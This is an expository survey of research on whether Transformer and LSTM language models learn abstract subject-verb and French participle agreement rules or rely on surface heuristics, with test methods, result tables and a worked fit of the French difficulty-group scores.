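# Whether Transformers learn abstract syntactic rules that LSTMs do not: the evidence from agreement

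## The agreement test and the two kinds of network

In English, as in many languages, a verb changes its form to match its subject, as in *the key is* and *the keys are*. Linguists call this match *agreement*, and they call the singular or plural feature *number*. Since 2016 researchers have used agreement to find out how much grammar language models learn from text. A language model gives a probability to every word that could come next. For example, after "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully", *blue* is likely and *refrigerator* is not (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025, *N-gram Language Models*). Today's language models are neural networks, and training adjusts their weights until they predict a large body of text well, without identifying subjects for them. If a model still picks the right verb form when the subject is far away, it may have learned a rule about subjects, or a simpler strategy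 that usually gives the same answer.

The LSTM (long short-term memory), introduced in 1997, was a standard choice for language modelling until the late 2010s. The Transformer, introduced in 2017, now underlies almost every large language model. Transformers usually score higher on agreement tests, and the gap is widest on the hardest sentences. Some researchers conclude that Transformers have learned abstract syntax that LSTMs have not. Others argue that both networks follow surface patterns, or that differences in size and training explain the gap.

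### The noun in the way

In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb *are* agrees with the plural subject *keys*, even though the noun right before the verb, *cabinet*, is singular. Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, use the term attractor for a noun like *cabinet*, which stands between the subject and the verb and has the opposite number from the subject. The term comes from research on people, who sometimes make the verb agree with the attractor. English speakers produce "The key to the cabinets were rusty" more easily than "The key to the cabinet were rusty", and readers get past the wrong verb faster in the first sentence, as von der Malsburg and Padó (2026) recount in *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing*.

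The rule "agree with the nearest noun" usually works, because in most sentences the nearest noun is the subject. Linzen and colleagues gave one network only the nouns of each sentence, in order, and it still predicted the verb's number correctly in about 95 percent of cases. High accuracy on ordinary sentences is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned grammar. Sentences with attractors are more useful, because the nearest-noun rule always fails when the attractor is the last noun before the verb.

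Relative clauses, which have their own verb and describe a noun, make agreement harder. In "The keys that the guard carries are heavy", the attractor *guard* is the subject of a singular verb, *carries*, so even the rule "agree with the most recent subject" fails. English also lets the writer drop *that*, which leaves no word to mark where the relative clause begins. Grammar doesn't limit how many words can separate a verb from its subject, but the relation between the two stays the same.

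### How the test works

1. Take a sentence with a present-tense verb and cut it off just before the verb: "The keys to the cabinet".
2. Feed those words to the model, which returns a probability for every word in its vocabulary.
3. Look up the correct form of the verb and the form with the other number. The model passes if P(are | The keys to the cabinet) is greater than P(is | The keys to the cabinet).
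4. Do the same for every test sentence. The share of passes is the agreement accuracy.

Random guessing would score 50 percent, but the better baseline depends on the sentences. In the Wikipedia text that Linzen and colleagues collected, 68 percent of the subjects were singular, so a program that always answered "singular" would have scored 68 percent. Researchers usually report accuracy separately for sentences with no attractor, one attractor, two and so on.

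Linzen and colleagues took their test sentences from Wikipedia. *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically* (Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues, 2018) draws on treebanks, which are collections of sentences with hand-checked grammatical annotation, and requires at least three words between the two that agree. Other studies fill templates from word lists. Some studies score the whole sentence instead of stopping at the verb. Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025) did this in *MultiBLiMP 1.0*, a test set covering 101 languages, because the verb comes before its subject in some of them.

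The standing objection to the agreement test is that probability and grammaticality are different things. A grammatical sentence can be very improbable because few people would ever want to say it. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, treat a sentence's probability as depending on both how likely its message is and whether its wording follows the grammar. GPT-2, a Transformer language model from 2019, gives "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", although only the second is grammatical, because people write about one moon far more often than about several. Comparing those two sentences therefore doesn't test grammar alone. When two sentences differ only in the verb's form, their messages are nearly the same, so most of the message's influence cancels out. Critics reply that people can judge a sentence on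 its own, and that if a model had real grammatical knowledge, a single probability cut-off should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Hu and colleagues answer that no such cut-off should be expected because messages vary so much in probability, and their account favours the agreement test over a cut-off.

### What the score leaves out

The test compares the probabilities of only two words. If the correct verb is *are*, a model that gives *are* a probability of 0.04 and *is* 0.03 passes, however it distributes the remaining 0.93. Accuracy also doesn't reflect the size of the margin, which is why Jumelet and colleagues report the average difference in log probability alongside it.

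A model's score also depends on which verbs are tested. Newman, Ang and colleagues (2021), in *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, imagine a language with only two verbs, *be* and *exist*, and a model that prefers *are* to *is* but *exists* to *exist* after "The keys to the cabinet". The model gets full marks if the test uses only *be*, but half marks if it uses both verbs. If *are* and *exist* together hold 0.7 of the probability, a verb drawn at random from the model will be correct 70 percent of the time, which gives a third score for the same model and sentence.

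The differences are large in real models. Newman and colleagues tested GPT-2 on sentences with a prepositional phrase between subject and verb, as in the cabinet sentence. It scored 96 percent with the few verbs in the usual templates and 76 percent over 1,265 verbs. When each verb was weighted by how likely the model was to produce it, the score was 84 percent. Verbs that were very unlikely in context lowered the score most. High accuracy on a standard test set thus shows that a model inflects the listed verbs correctly, and most lists contain common verbs. *Does BERT agree?* (2019) uses a broader score, which compares the average probability of all correct words of the right category with that of all incorrect ones.

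Word frequency can also bias the answer. In English the plural present form is the same as the infinitive (*they greet*, *to greet*), so it occurs more often than the singular form. A network that falls back on raw frequency will lean towards the plural and would score well on a test with mostly plural subjects, so a balanced test set needs both singular and plural subjects.

### How each network carries number to the verb

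To predict the verb in the cabinet sentence, a network must still have the grammatical number of *keys* available after processing *cabinet*. LSTMs and Transformers keep this information available in different ways.

An LSTM takes in the sentence one word at a time. After each word it updates its state, a list of numbers whose length never changes, and that state is all that remains of the earlier words. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *RNNs and LSTMs*, note that in recurrent networks, the family to which LSTMs belong, the state can in principle hold information from the very start of the text. Every new word, though, can overwrite what is there. An LSTM controls the overwriting with gates, values between 0 and 1 that the network computes afresh at each word. For a single unit of the state the update is

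new content = forget gate × old content + input gate × candidate

where the candidate is what the current word would write. A forget gate of 1 keeps the old content whole (the name is misleading) and an input gate of 0 keeps the current word out. A third gate, the output gate, sets how much of the content reaches the prediction.

A unit could handle a plural subject as follows. At *keys* the forget gate drops to 0 and clears the unit, and the input gate opens and stores "plural". At *to*, *the* and *cabinet* the forget gate stays near 1 and the input gate near 0, so the stored value barely changes. Just before the verb the output gate opens, and the stored value raises the probability of plural verbs. In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) found two units that behave very much like this in an LSTM with 1,300 units,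 one for singular subjects and one for plural. They also found other units in the same network that took on the number of the last noun. One LSTM can thus contain both something close to the grammatical solution and the nearest-noun rule.

A Transformer keeps a separate vector for every word, rather than a single running state for the sentence, and updates these vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, the network computes a weight for each word that the current word may draw on, then adds the weighted average of those words' vectors to the current word's own. This operation is called attention, and each layer runs several copies of it, called heads, in parallel. Because the average doesn't depend on word order, each vector must also include information about its word's position.

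In the cabinet sentence, the network predicts the verb at *cabinet*, the last word so far. A Transformer head that puts most of its weight on *keys* can retrieve the plural in one step, even if twenty words stand in between, whereas an LSTM would have to preserve it through all twenty. Tran, Bisazza and Monz (2018) describe this contrast in *The Importance of Being Recurrent for Modeling Hierarchical Structure*. But direct access only helps if the head puts its weight on the right noun, and nothing in the design marks *keys* rather than *cabinet* as the subject. When Tran and colleagues trained Transformers to predict the verb's number, some heads in the upper layers often gave the subject the largest weight, though less often as the distance between subject and verb grew. The LSTM was still more accurate in their experiments.

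### Left context and both sides

The procedure above is for models that process text from left to right, as LSTM language models normally do and Transformers of the GPT family also do. BERT, a Transformer that Google released in 2018, is instead trained to fill in hidden words using the words on both sides. Goldberg (2019), in *Assessing BERT's Syntactic Abilities*, adapted the test by giving BERT the complete sentence with only the verb masked and comparing the scores of the two verb forms in that position.

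BERT sees the words after the verb, which a left-to-right model does not. In a sentence like "The keys to the cabinet ___ antiques", the word *antiques* shows that the verb is plural. Goldberg therefore dropped the cases with *is* and *are* from the test sentences taken from real text. On the remaining sentences from the 2016 test set, BERT chose correctly 96 to 97 percent of the time, with no real decline as the number of attractors rose from one to four. He had expected a network built on attention alone to do badly. He also warned against comparing his numbers with the older LSTM results, since BERT had the words after the verb, a larger training corpus and a somewhat different set of sentences.

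### The results of 2016 and 2018

Linzen and colleagues began the modern line of work with a small LSTM of 50 units and about 1.35 million sentences from Wikipedia, most of which they kept for testing. One of their several training methods was direct supervision, in which the network received the words before the verb and was trained on the correct answer, "singular" or "plural". Trained this way, it made errors in 0.83 percent of the test sentences. The error rate rose gradually with the number of attractors, reaching 17.6 percent with four. Among sentences with a single attractor, errors were more common when the attractor was in a relative clause, and most common, at 25 percent, when that clause lacked *that*.

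The same kind of network trained only to predict the next word did much worse. It made errors on 6.78 percent of all sentences, more than the network that was given only nouns, and did worse than chance on the hardest sentences. A much larger Google LSTM, with 8,192 units in each of two layers and trained on a billion words, still made errors on 28.5 percent of sentences with just one attractor, compared with 32.6 percent for the small language model on the same sentences. Linzen and colleagues concluded that LSTMs can learn agreement if they are explicitly trained on it, but that training on next-word prediction is not enough.

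That conclusion lasted about two years. Gulordava and colleagues trained LSTMs on next-word prediction alone, using 90 million words of Wikipedia text for each of four languages. They tried 68 configurations per language and picked the best five by perplexity, the usual measure of how badly a language model predicts text outside its training data. Singh (2023), in *N-Grams and Language Models*, writes perplexity as P(w₁ … w_N)^(−1/N), where P is the product of the probabilities the model gave to the N words that actually occurred. A model that gives each word a probability of 1/50 has a perplexity of 50, as if it were choosing among fifty equally likely words. Lower is better, and perplexities are comparable only for the same text and vocabulary.

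The tuned LSTMs reached an agreement accuracy of 96.1 percent in Russian, 94.7 in Hebrew, 92.1 in Italian and 81.0 in English, and they did only moderately worse on grammatical nonsense. The English figure comes from only 41 sentences, some of them ambiguous, but it is well above the 65.9 percent that comes from always choosing the more frequent form. An LSTM limited to five words at a time scored 70.2, so the longer memory helped. On sentences from the 2016 test set, the new model clearly beat the far larger Google network and came close to the one with direct supervision. Gulordava and colleagues attributed this to careful tuning, though they did not establish which differences mattered.

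They also found that LSTMs with lower perplexity had higher agreement accuracy, with correlations from −0.55 in Hebrew to −0.78 in English. In their view, learning abstract syntax is part of getting better at predicting words. The correlation fits that view, but it would also appear if larger and better-trained networks improved at everything. A larger hidden layer was the best predictor of low perplexity.

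Researchers still use the test on much larger Transformers. The largest model in each family that Jumelet and colleagues tried scored between 96.0 and 99.5 percent on English. Across the full set of languages, attractors still shrank the margin between the right and wrong forms. In *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence*, Studdiford and Misra (2026) used sentences with zero to three attractors to test two models that accept both text and images, and accuracy fell as the number of attractors increased.

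## What separates an abstract rule from a surface heuristic

When accuracy falls with each added attractor, the model may have a rule about subjects that it applies imperfectly, or it may have no such rule and do well only where a cruder strategy happens to work. A surface heuristic computes the verb's form from the sentence as a string of words, using their order, their identity or a count of them. An abstract generalisation refers to grammatical relations, and it holds whatever the words are and however many stand between the two that agree. Wei, Garrette and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers*, write the English rule as

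NUMBER(subject) = NUMBER(verb)

The hard part of agreement is finding the subject, because it has no fixed position in the string. A network has to work out, in some form, which noun belongs with which verb. Even the heuristic "agree with the last noun" takes some abstraction, since the network must know which words are nouns and which of those are plural. But the heuristic doesn't include any relation between the noun and the verb.

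### Linear and hierarchical rules

McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, give names to two candidate rules for agreement. AGREE-RECENT matches each verb to the most recent noun. It is a linear rule, because word order alone defines it. AGREE-SUBJECT matches each verb to its subject and is a hierarchical rule, because the subject depends on how phrases nest inside one another. Another linear rule, "agree with the first noun", also has its advocates. *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019) mentions it as a rival explanation for the good scores of recurrent networks on nonsense sentences. The three rules give these answers:

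| Words before the verb | Subject rule (correct) | First noun | Last noun |
|---|---|---|---|
| The keys to the cabinet … | are | are | is |
| Behind the cabinet the keys … | are | is | are |
| In the drawer the keys to the cabinet … | are | is | is |
| The keys that the guard … | carries | carry | carries |
| The keys that the guard carries … | are | are | is |

A majority count also fails in the drawer sentence, because two of the three nouns are singular. The last two rows come from a single sentence with two verbs. Agreeing with the last noun gives the right form for *carries* but the wrong one for *are*, and agreeing with the first noun does the opposite, so neither rule gets both verbs right.

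A test set therefore has to include sentences that rule out each surface heuristic. Lappin (2026), in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, illustrates hierarchical agreement with a series that begins "The students submit a final project". Each later sentence puts more words between *students* and *submit*, until three other nouns, for a program, a department and a colleague, stand closer to the verb than its subject does. This rules out the last-noun rule. But *students* is the first noun in every sentence, so a network using the first-noun rule would get all of them right.

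The same contrast appears in how English forms questions. To turn "Your zebras that don't dance do chuckle" into a question, speakers move the main clause's auxiliary to the front, which gives "Do your zebras that don't dance chuckle?" A linear rule that moves the first auxiliary gives "Don't your zebras that dance do chuckle?" McCoy and colleagues call these rules MOVE-MAIN and MOVE-FIRST.

### Four things "abstract" can mean

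Lasri, Lenci and Poibeau (2022), in *Does BERT really agree?*, follow Noam Chomsky in defining an abstract rule as one that doesn't depend on what the words mean and that follows the sentence's hierarchical structure instead of its linear order. Researchers also use "abstract" for a rule that extends to deeper nesting, and for one that several constructions share. A network's rule can have any of these properties without the others.

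Independence from particular words is the easiest property to separate from sensitivity to structure. Most English speakers accept "the gorp adds nothing" and reject "the gorp add nothing" without knowing what a gorp is. AGREE-RECENT would also get this right, because it needs only the noun's number, but it ignores structure. This limits what nonsense sentences can prove. When Gulordava and colleagues swapped in random words of the same category, they removed the help that meaning and familiar word combinations might give, but the nouns stayed in the same places, so a positional heuristic would still work.

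By contrast, a network may handle structure only with certain words. Newman and colleagues tested BERT on sentences with object relative clauses, such as "The keys that the guard carries are heavy". It scored over 94 percent on the verbs that made up the top 90 percent of its probability, and under 80 percent on very unlikely verbs. Lasri and colleagues found a sharper split: BERT handled attractors well in meaningful sentences, but in meaningless ones its accuracy dropped close to chance whenever the agreement crossed a phrase containing an attractor. It lost little accuracy on meaningless sentences without an attractor. So its agreement did not depend on particular words in simple sentences, but probably did in harder ones.

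An abstract agreement rule should also hold under deeper nesting. Grammar allows a relative clause inside a relative clause, as in "The keys that the guard that the visitors like carries are heavy", and sets no limit on the depth. A network may respect structure at one level of nesting but have no mechanism that works at two. *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020) reports that a recurrent network's grammar-sensitive agreement mechanisms covered only one degree of nesting.

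*Generalizations across filler-gap dependencies in neural language models* (2024) points out that a learner could acquire each construction separately, given enough examples, or form one shared representation and extend it from a few constructions to the rest. McCoy and colleagues trained one recurrent network on both questions and agreement. The question examples fitted only the hierarchical rule, while the agreement examples fitted either the hierarchical or the linear rule. On agreement sentences where the rules differ, the network chose the right verb 17 percent of the time, up from 4 percent with agreement training alone. When they added auxiliaries to the agreement sentences, the figure rose to 99 percent, but they suspect that the question data then supplied examples of long-distance agreement. If so, the network had learned a hierarchical rule for questions and kept a linear one for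 agreement.

Sharing can also occur without full independence from words. In "I wonder what the lion ate", *what* is the object of *ate* but stands at the front of its clause, leaving a gap after the verb. "It was the gazelle that the lion ate" has the same kind of gap in a different construction. Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, looked for a common mechanism in Transformers of 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters. Their method is an intervention, a change made inside a network to see whether its output changes:

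1. Run the model on two sentences that differ in one word, one with a gap and one without.
2. Learn a direction in the model's internal activations such that copying the value along it from the first sentence to the second makes the model expect a gap there too.
3. Apply the direction learned on one construction to sentences of another, and measure how far the model's predictions shift.

The shift transferred across seven constructions, but much more weakly to two control tasks, one of which was subject-verb agreement. Transfer was weaker when one sentence had *who* and the other *what*, even within a single construction, although this difference plays no role in the usual grammatical account of these gaps. Transfer from one-clause to two-clause sentences was also weak. These Transformers seem to use a shared mechanism for several constructions, but it depends partly on the kind of word involved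 and extends poorly across a clause boundary.

### Between the extremes

Wei and colleagues describe three possible learners. An *idealised symbolic learner* applies the rule to every word without error, while an *item-specific learner* has learned only which words have occurred together. Between these extremes, a *symbolic learner with noisy observations* has the right rule but sometimes misclassifies singular words as plural or plural words as singular. Few researchers now think that a large language model matches either extreme.

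To test these, they trained BERT from scratch on Wikipedia, so that they knew which subjects and verbs had appeared together in its training sentences. They combined 200 nouns, 336 verbs and 56 sentence frames into about 7.5 million nonsense sentences. BERT's error rate was 15.6 percent on subject-verb pairs that had appeared together in training and 17.6 percent on pairs that had not. A table of memorised pairs would have been wrong half the time on the new pairs, so memorisation alone cannot explain BERT's performance.

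BERT does not apply a perfect rule either, because the relative frequency of verb forms affects its accuracy. In the training text, for example, *combat* occurs 102 times as often as *combats*, partly because it is also a noun. On nonsense sentences, BERT made errors 62.5 percent of the time when the wrong verb form was at least 16 times as common as the right one, and 2.2 percent of the time when the right form was that much more common. Wei and colleagues favour the view that BERT is a noisy rule-follower, with a reservation. Using probes, small classifiers trained to read a property from a network's activations, they found that errors on rare verbs came from misjudging the verb's number. Misjudging number did not explain why BERT preferred a competing form that was much more common.

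Their three hypotheses leave out word-order heuristics. A network that always made the verb agree with the first noun would also do well on unseen pairs, because it would ignore which words were paired. The experiment is therefore a better test of whether a network depends on particular words than of whether it depends on structure.

Another intermediate position is a collection of heuristics that together approximate the rule. For example, "agree with the first noun, but skip any noun that follows a preposition" gets four of the five rows in the table above right, including the drawer sentence, and fails only on *carries*. Adding "right after *that*, agree with the next noun" fixes *carries*, but the combination fails again if the writer drops *that*, as in "The keys the guard carries are heavy". Each added heuristic covers one template, and a network with enough of them would match the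 subject rule on every template in a given test.

Lasri and colleagues suspect that BERT is in roughly this position. When they replaced words one at a time in sentences with attractors, the words close to the verb mattered most, even those inside a relative clause, which should not affect the agreement. Some of BERT's knowledge also seems tied to particular verbs. It did poorly on nonsense versions of "The boy knows the girls play", in which *the girls* could at first be the object of *knows*, but recovered when *that* marked the start of the new clause.

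### Whether word-bound patterns count as grammar

How much such findings count against a network depends on one's theory of grammar. In *Language Models as Models of Language*, Millière (2024) describes the generative view, founded by Chomsky, that people can produce and understand an unlimited number of sentences because they apply unconscious rules to hierarchical structures. The rules operate on categories such as noun and verb, while facts about individual words, including how common they are, belong to a separate lexicon. By this standard, a pattern that works for *be* but fails for *exist* isn't the agreement rule, however often it gives the right answer.

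Constructionists don't draw a sharp line between words and rules. Weissweiler, Mahowald and Goldberg (2025), in *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules*, describe a language as a network of constructions, which are learned pairings of a form with a function. Some are single words, some are fully general patterns, and many combine fixed words with open slots. The slots in "X is the new Y" accept new material such as "Semiconductor chips are the new oil", but not "Orange is the new oil". The pattern in "He charmed his way into the meeting" allows many verbs but requires the noun *way*. Speakers know these patterns as part of their grammar and are sensitive to how often they hear them. On this view, a neural network that gets agreement right more often with common verbs may be doing something that people do.

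Weissweiler and colleagues also cite a study in which laypeople's judgments of long-distance dependencies depended more on the particular words than linguists' judgments did. If ordinary speakers fall short of the idealised rule, it is strange to hold a network to it. Generative linguists reply by distinguishing competence, what a speaker knows, from performance, what the speaker does with limited memory and attention. On this view, people's agreement errors with "the key to the cabinets" are failures of performance and leave the rule intact. Wei and colleagues' idea of a noisy rule-follower is much the same defence applied to a network.

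The dispute has limited bearing on agreement. Weissweiler and colleagues accept rule-like constructions as a limiting case, and English agreement comes close to it because it applies to nearly any noun and any present-tense verb. Constructionists can accept a network that does worse with rare verbs, but not one that makes verbs agree with the last noun, because English has no such construction. Boguraev and colleagues note that nobody has settled how systematic a behaviour must be to count as rule-like, in networks or in people.

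### What each hypothesis predicts

The hypotheses differ most clearly on three kinds of test. One kind uses hard sentences, in which word order misleads. In *Assessing the Capacity of Transformer to Abstract Syntactic Representations*, Li, Wisniewski and Crabbé (2022) grade the difficulty of French sentences by how many of five heuristics give the right form.

| What the network has | Hard sentences | Meaningless sentences | Deeper nesting |
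|---|---|---|---|
| One word-order heuristic | Wrong almost every time the heuristic picks a noun of the wrong number | No drop | Right only where the heuristic happens to give the subject's number |
| Memorised word pairs | Depends on which pairs occurred in training | Near chance | Depends on which pairs occurred in training |
| Many heuristics, some tied to words or templates | Accuracy falls as fewer heuristics favour the right form | Falls, most of all with attractors | Falls sharply beyond the depths common in training |
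| Subject rule with uncertain word knowledge | High, with errors mostly on rare words | Small drop, mostly on rare words | Steady, until memory runs out |
| Ideal subject rule | Same as easy sentences | No drop | No drop at any depth |

The crudest heuristic and the ideal rule make the same prediction for meaningless sentences, so that test is informative only if the sentences are also hard. The predictions for nesting also need careful interpretation, because a drop in accuracy at greater depth could come from limited memory, as it does in people.

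A network that has lost track of the subject should guess the verb form and score about 50 percent. A score well below that means that something is pushing it towards the wrong form, such as the number of another noun. In *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, Lakretz, Desbordes and Hupkes (2021) found that accuracy fell from near perfect to below chance when they added three words between an inner subject and its verb, changing "The keys that the man holds" to "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds". The added words don't contain a clause, so the number of nested clauses can't explain the fall.

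## The French agreement test sorted by difficulty

Scores below 50 percent on hard sentences are also central to the case that Transformers learn something LSTMs don't. In *Are Transformers a Modern Version of ELIZA?*, Li, Wisniewski and Crabbé (2021) tested both kinds of network on a French agreement rule and sorted the test sentences by how misleading their word order is. ELIZA was a 1960s chatbot that built its replies by matching patterns in the user's words, and the title refers to the possibility that neural networks choose verb forms in much the same way. Li and colleagues concluded that Transformers, unlike LSTMs, capture a fair amount of grammatical structure.

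### A participle that agrees with its object

French often forms the past tense with *avoir* ("have") and a past participle, as in *Le directeur a accepté les offres* ("The director has accepted the offers"). The participle stays in its default masculine singular form, here *accepté*, unless the direct object comes before it. It then adds *-e* for a feminine object and *-s* for a plural one. *A Challenge Set Approach to Evaluating Machine Translation* (2017) illustrates both cases. *La femme qui a vu une souris* ("the woman who saw a mouse") keeps the default form because the object, *une souris*, comes after the verb. *La femme que votre frère a vue* ("the woman that your brother saw") needs the feminine *vue*. Two of the three translation systems in that study wrote *vu* in the second sentence.

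The object comes first in relative clauses that begin with *que* ("that"), such as *Les offres que le directeur a acceptées* ("The offers that the director has accepted"). Choosing *acceptées* requires recognizing that *que* is the object of the participle and refers back to *offres*. This is harder than ordinary subject-verb agreement for two reasons. *Que* and the auxiliary always separate the noun from the participle. The auxiliary also agrees with the subject of the relative clause, so here the singular *a* ("has") comes just before the plural participle.

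Object–past-participle agreement is also rare. Li and colleagues found only 10,377 sentences with a relative clause of this kind in the Wikipedia training text, or 0.35 percent of the total. A tenth of those broke the rule, which speakers often ignore in everyday French, so the models had roughly 9,300 correct examples to learn from.

### The test sentences and the two networks

To build the test, Li and colleagues ran an automatic parser over 8.6 million sentences from the French books of Project Gutenberg, a free online library. They extracted the sentences in which a noun, the object pronoun *que*, a form of *avoir* and a participle had the right grammatical relations. They tested only number, not gender. They discarded every sentence in which the noun and the participle did not match, which removed sentences whose writers ignored the rule and probably many where the parser had picked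 the wrong noun. They also excluded two difficult constructions: relative clauses that reach across a second clause ("the offers that Peter says that Mary has accepted") and pairs of nouns joined by *and*.

The final test set has 68,497 sentences, 65 percent of them with a singular participle. To check their extraction method, Li and colleagues ran it on text that linguists had annotated by hand, and it found 102 of the 104 relevant sentences. In *SyntaxGym pour le français* (2026), Bladier, Deulofeu and Nasr present a French test of several constructions, whose sentence pairs they validated by hand.

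Both networks read from left to right and learned from the same 80 million words of French Wikipedia. The LSTM has two layers. The Transformer has sixteen layers with sixteen attention heads each, and more than twice as many parameters, a difference discussed in a later section. Li and colleagues tried twelve training configurations for the LSTM and six for the Transformer, then averaged the results of the three with the lowest perplexity for each network. The Transformers predicted text better overall, with perplexities of 28 to 31, compared with 38 to 41 for the LSTMs.

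The LSTM chose correctly between the singular and plural participle 80.8 percent of the time, and the Transformer 93.5 percent. Always choosing the singular would have been correct 65 percent of the time.

Both networks did worse as the distance between noun and participle grew. With three or four words between them, the LSTM scored 82.9 percent and the Transformer 95.1. With thirteen or fourteen, the LSTM scored 69.3 percent and the Transformer 83.1. The Transformer lost nearly as many points as the LSTM, even though attention gives it direct access to the noun.

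The shortest distance was an exception. French allows the subject to follow the participle, as in *Les offres qu'a acceptées le directeur*, so that only *que* and the auxiliary separate the noun and participle. Accuracy at this distance fell to 73.1 percent for the LSTM and 88.0 percent for the Transformer. When the auxiliary right before the participle differed from it in number, the LSTM dropped to 41.9 percent, while the Transformer stayed at about 80.

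### Four surface heuristics

Li and colleagues then tested four heuristics that use no grammatical analysis. Each gives the participle the number of something easy to find in the string.

| The participle takes the number of … | Accuracy on the 68,497 sentences |
|---|---|
| the first noun | 69.5% |
| the last noun | 88.6% |
| the last word that shows number | 60.3% |
| the majority of words that show number | 70.0% |

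Adhiguna Kuncoro, Chris Dyer, John Hale and Phil Blunsom described the first-noun heuristic in a 2018 conference poster as a simple way to score well on agreement tests. Li and colleagues and Lakretz and colleagues both credit them with the idea.

The last-noun heuristic beats the LSTM by almost eight points and comes within five points of the Transformer, probably because the subject of a French relative clause is often a pronoun. In *Les offres qu'il a acceptées* ("The offers that he has accepted"), no other noun comes between *offres* and the participle, so the last noun is the object that the participle agrees with. High overall accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned grammar here too, although the sentences look difficult.

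In *Le nombre d'offres que le directeur a acceptées* ("The number of offers that the director has accepted"), the participle *acceptées* must be plural because the director accepted the offers.

1. The first noun is *nombre* ("number"), which is singular.
2. The last noun is *directeur*, also singular.
3. The last word that shows number is *a* ("has"), singular again.
4. Of the words that show number, *le*, *nombre*, *le*, *directeur* and *a* are singular and only *offres* is plural, so the majority is singular by five to one.

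Li and colleagues sort sentences into difficulty groups by how many of the four heuristics give the right form. All four give the wrong form for this sentence, so it is in group 0. Small changes to it produce an example for every other group, and the right answer is plural in all of them.

| Group | Words before *acceptées* | First noun | Last noun | Last marked word | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
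| 4 | Les offres que les directeurs ont … (The offers that the directors have …) | plural | plural | plural | plural |
| 3 | Le nombre d'offres qu'ils ont … (The number of offers that they have …) | singular | plural | plural | plural |
| 2 | Les offres qu'il a … (The offers that he has …) | plural | plural | singular | tie |
| 1 | Les offres que le directeur a … (The offers that the director has …) | plural | singular | singular | singular |
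| 0 | Le nombre d'offres que le directeur a … (The number of offers that the director has …) | singular | singular | singular | singular |

### Accuracy in each group

Almost half of the test sentences are in group 4, where any of the heuristics gives the right answer, and under 5 percent are in group 0. The overall scores therefore mostly reflect easy sentences. Sorting the results by group shows a much larger difference between the networks than the overall scores do.

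| Group | Sentences | LSTM | Transformer | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (easiest) | 32,311 | 96.4% | 99.0% | 2.6 |
| 3 | 13,222 | 84.0% | 95.1% | 11.1 |
| 2 | 8,869 | 66.5% | 89.5% | 23.0 |
| 1 | 10,946 | 55.7% | 84.2% | 28.5 |
| 0 (hardest) | 3,149 | 34.9% | 74.1% | 39.2 |

Accuracy falls at every step for both networks, but the LSTM loses more than 60 points from the easiest group to the hardest, while the Transformer loses about 25. Li and colleagues interpret the Transformer's 74.1 percent on the hardest group as a sign that it can extract abstract generalisations. They describe the LSTM's 34.9 percent as worse than random.

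Li and colleagues defined group 0 as the sentences for which all four heuristics give the wrong form. A network that followed one of the heuristics, or switched among them, would score 0 there, so the floor for this group is 0, not the 50 percent that random guessing would score in every group. The LSTM chose the correct form in 34.9 percent of these sentences. That figure is unstable, with a spread of 6.8 points either way across the three LSTMs.

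Lucky guesses could account for some of these successes. A network that guessed in 70 percent of the group 0 sentences and followed a heuristic in the rest would score 35 percent, like the LSTM. The LSTM can't be guessing that often everywhere, since it gets 96.4 percent right in group 4, but it might guess more when the cues conflict. Guessing alone can't explain the Transformer's 74.1 percent. To reach that score, it would need a better basis for its choice in at least 48 percent of the group 0 sentences, even if it guessed in all the others.

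### A formula with one parameter

The scores in groups 1 to 3 also contain information, and a rough calculation that does not appear in the paper helps to extract it. Suppose that a network gets a sentence right for some other reason with probability *p*. In the remaining cases it follows one of the four heuristics, picked at random. In group *k*, exactly *k* of the four heuristics are right, so

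accuracy in group *k* = *p* + (1 − *p*) × *k*/4

In group 0 the second term is zero, so *p* equals the accuracy. For the LSTM, *p* is 0.35, and the formula predicts 51, 67, 84 and 100 percent for groups 1 to 4. The LSTM scored 55.7, 66.5, 84.0 and 96.4 percent. For the Transformer, *p* is 0.74, and the formula predicts 81, 87, 94 and 100 percent. The Transformer scored 84.2, 89.5, 95.1 and 99.0 percent.

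Every prediction is within five points of the actual score. The prediction of 100 percent for group 4 doesn't depend on *p*, so it doesn't test the difference between the networks, but the predictions for the middle groups could have been wrong. On this description, both networks do the same two things, but the LSTM relies on surface cues in about two-thirds of cases and the Transformer in about a quarter. The networks would then differ only in degree, and the phrase "contrary to LSTMs" in Li and colleagues' conclusion would be too strong.

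But a good fit doesn't show that *p* measures syntax, because *p* covers every way of being right other than the four heuristics. The network may have found the object and copied its number, but it may equally have used an unlisted heuristic or a general bias towards one form that happens to be correct in these sentences.

Knowledge about words can also help. In *le nombre d'offres que le directeur a acceptées*, *que* refers to the second noun, *offres*. In *les propositions de la fédération qu'il a faites* ("the proposals of the federation that he has made"), from the same paper, it refers to the first, *propositions*. Both phrases have the order noun, *de*, noun, *que*, so you can't tell from word order alone which noun is the object. Readers can tell because people accept offers rather than numbers, and make proposals rather than federations. A network could do the same from word associations.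 Li and colleagues checked for this with meaningless sentences, which the next section covers.

### A fifth heuristic

The 2021 paper mentioned another possible heuristic, taking the noun just to the left of the relative pronoun, but Li and colleagues left it out because they wanted heuristics that would work for agreement in general. They added it in a follow-up journal article, *Assessing the Capacity of Transformer to Abstract Syntactic Representations* (2023). On the same 68,497 sentences, the noun before the nearest *que* has the right number 95.7 percent of the time, compared with scores of 94.6 percent for the follow-up's newly trained Transformers and 82.1 percent for the LSTMs.

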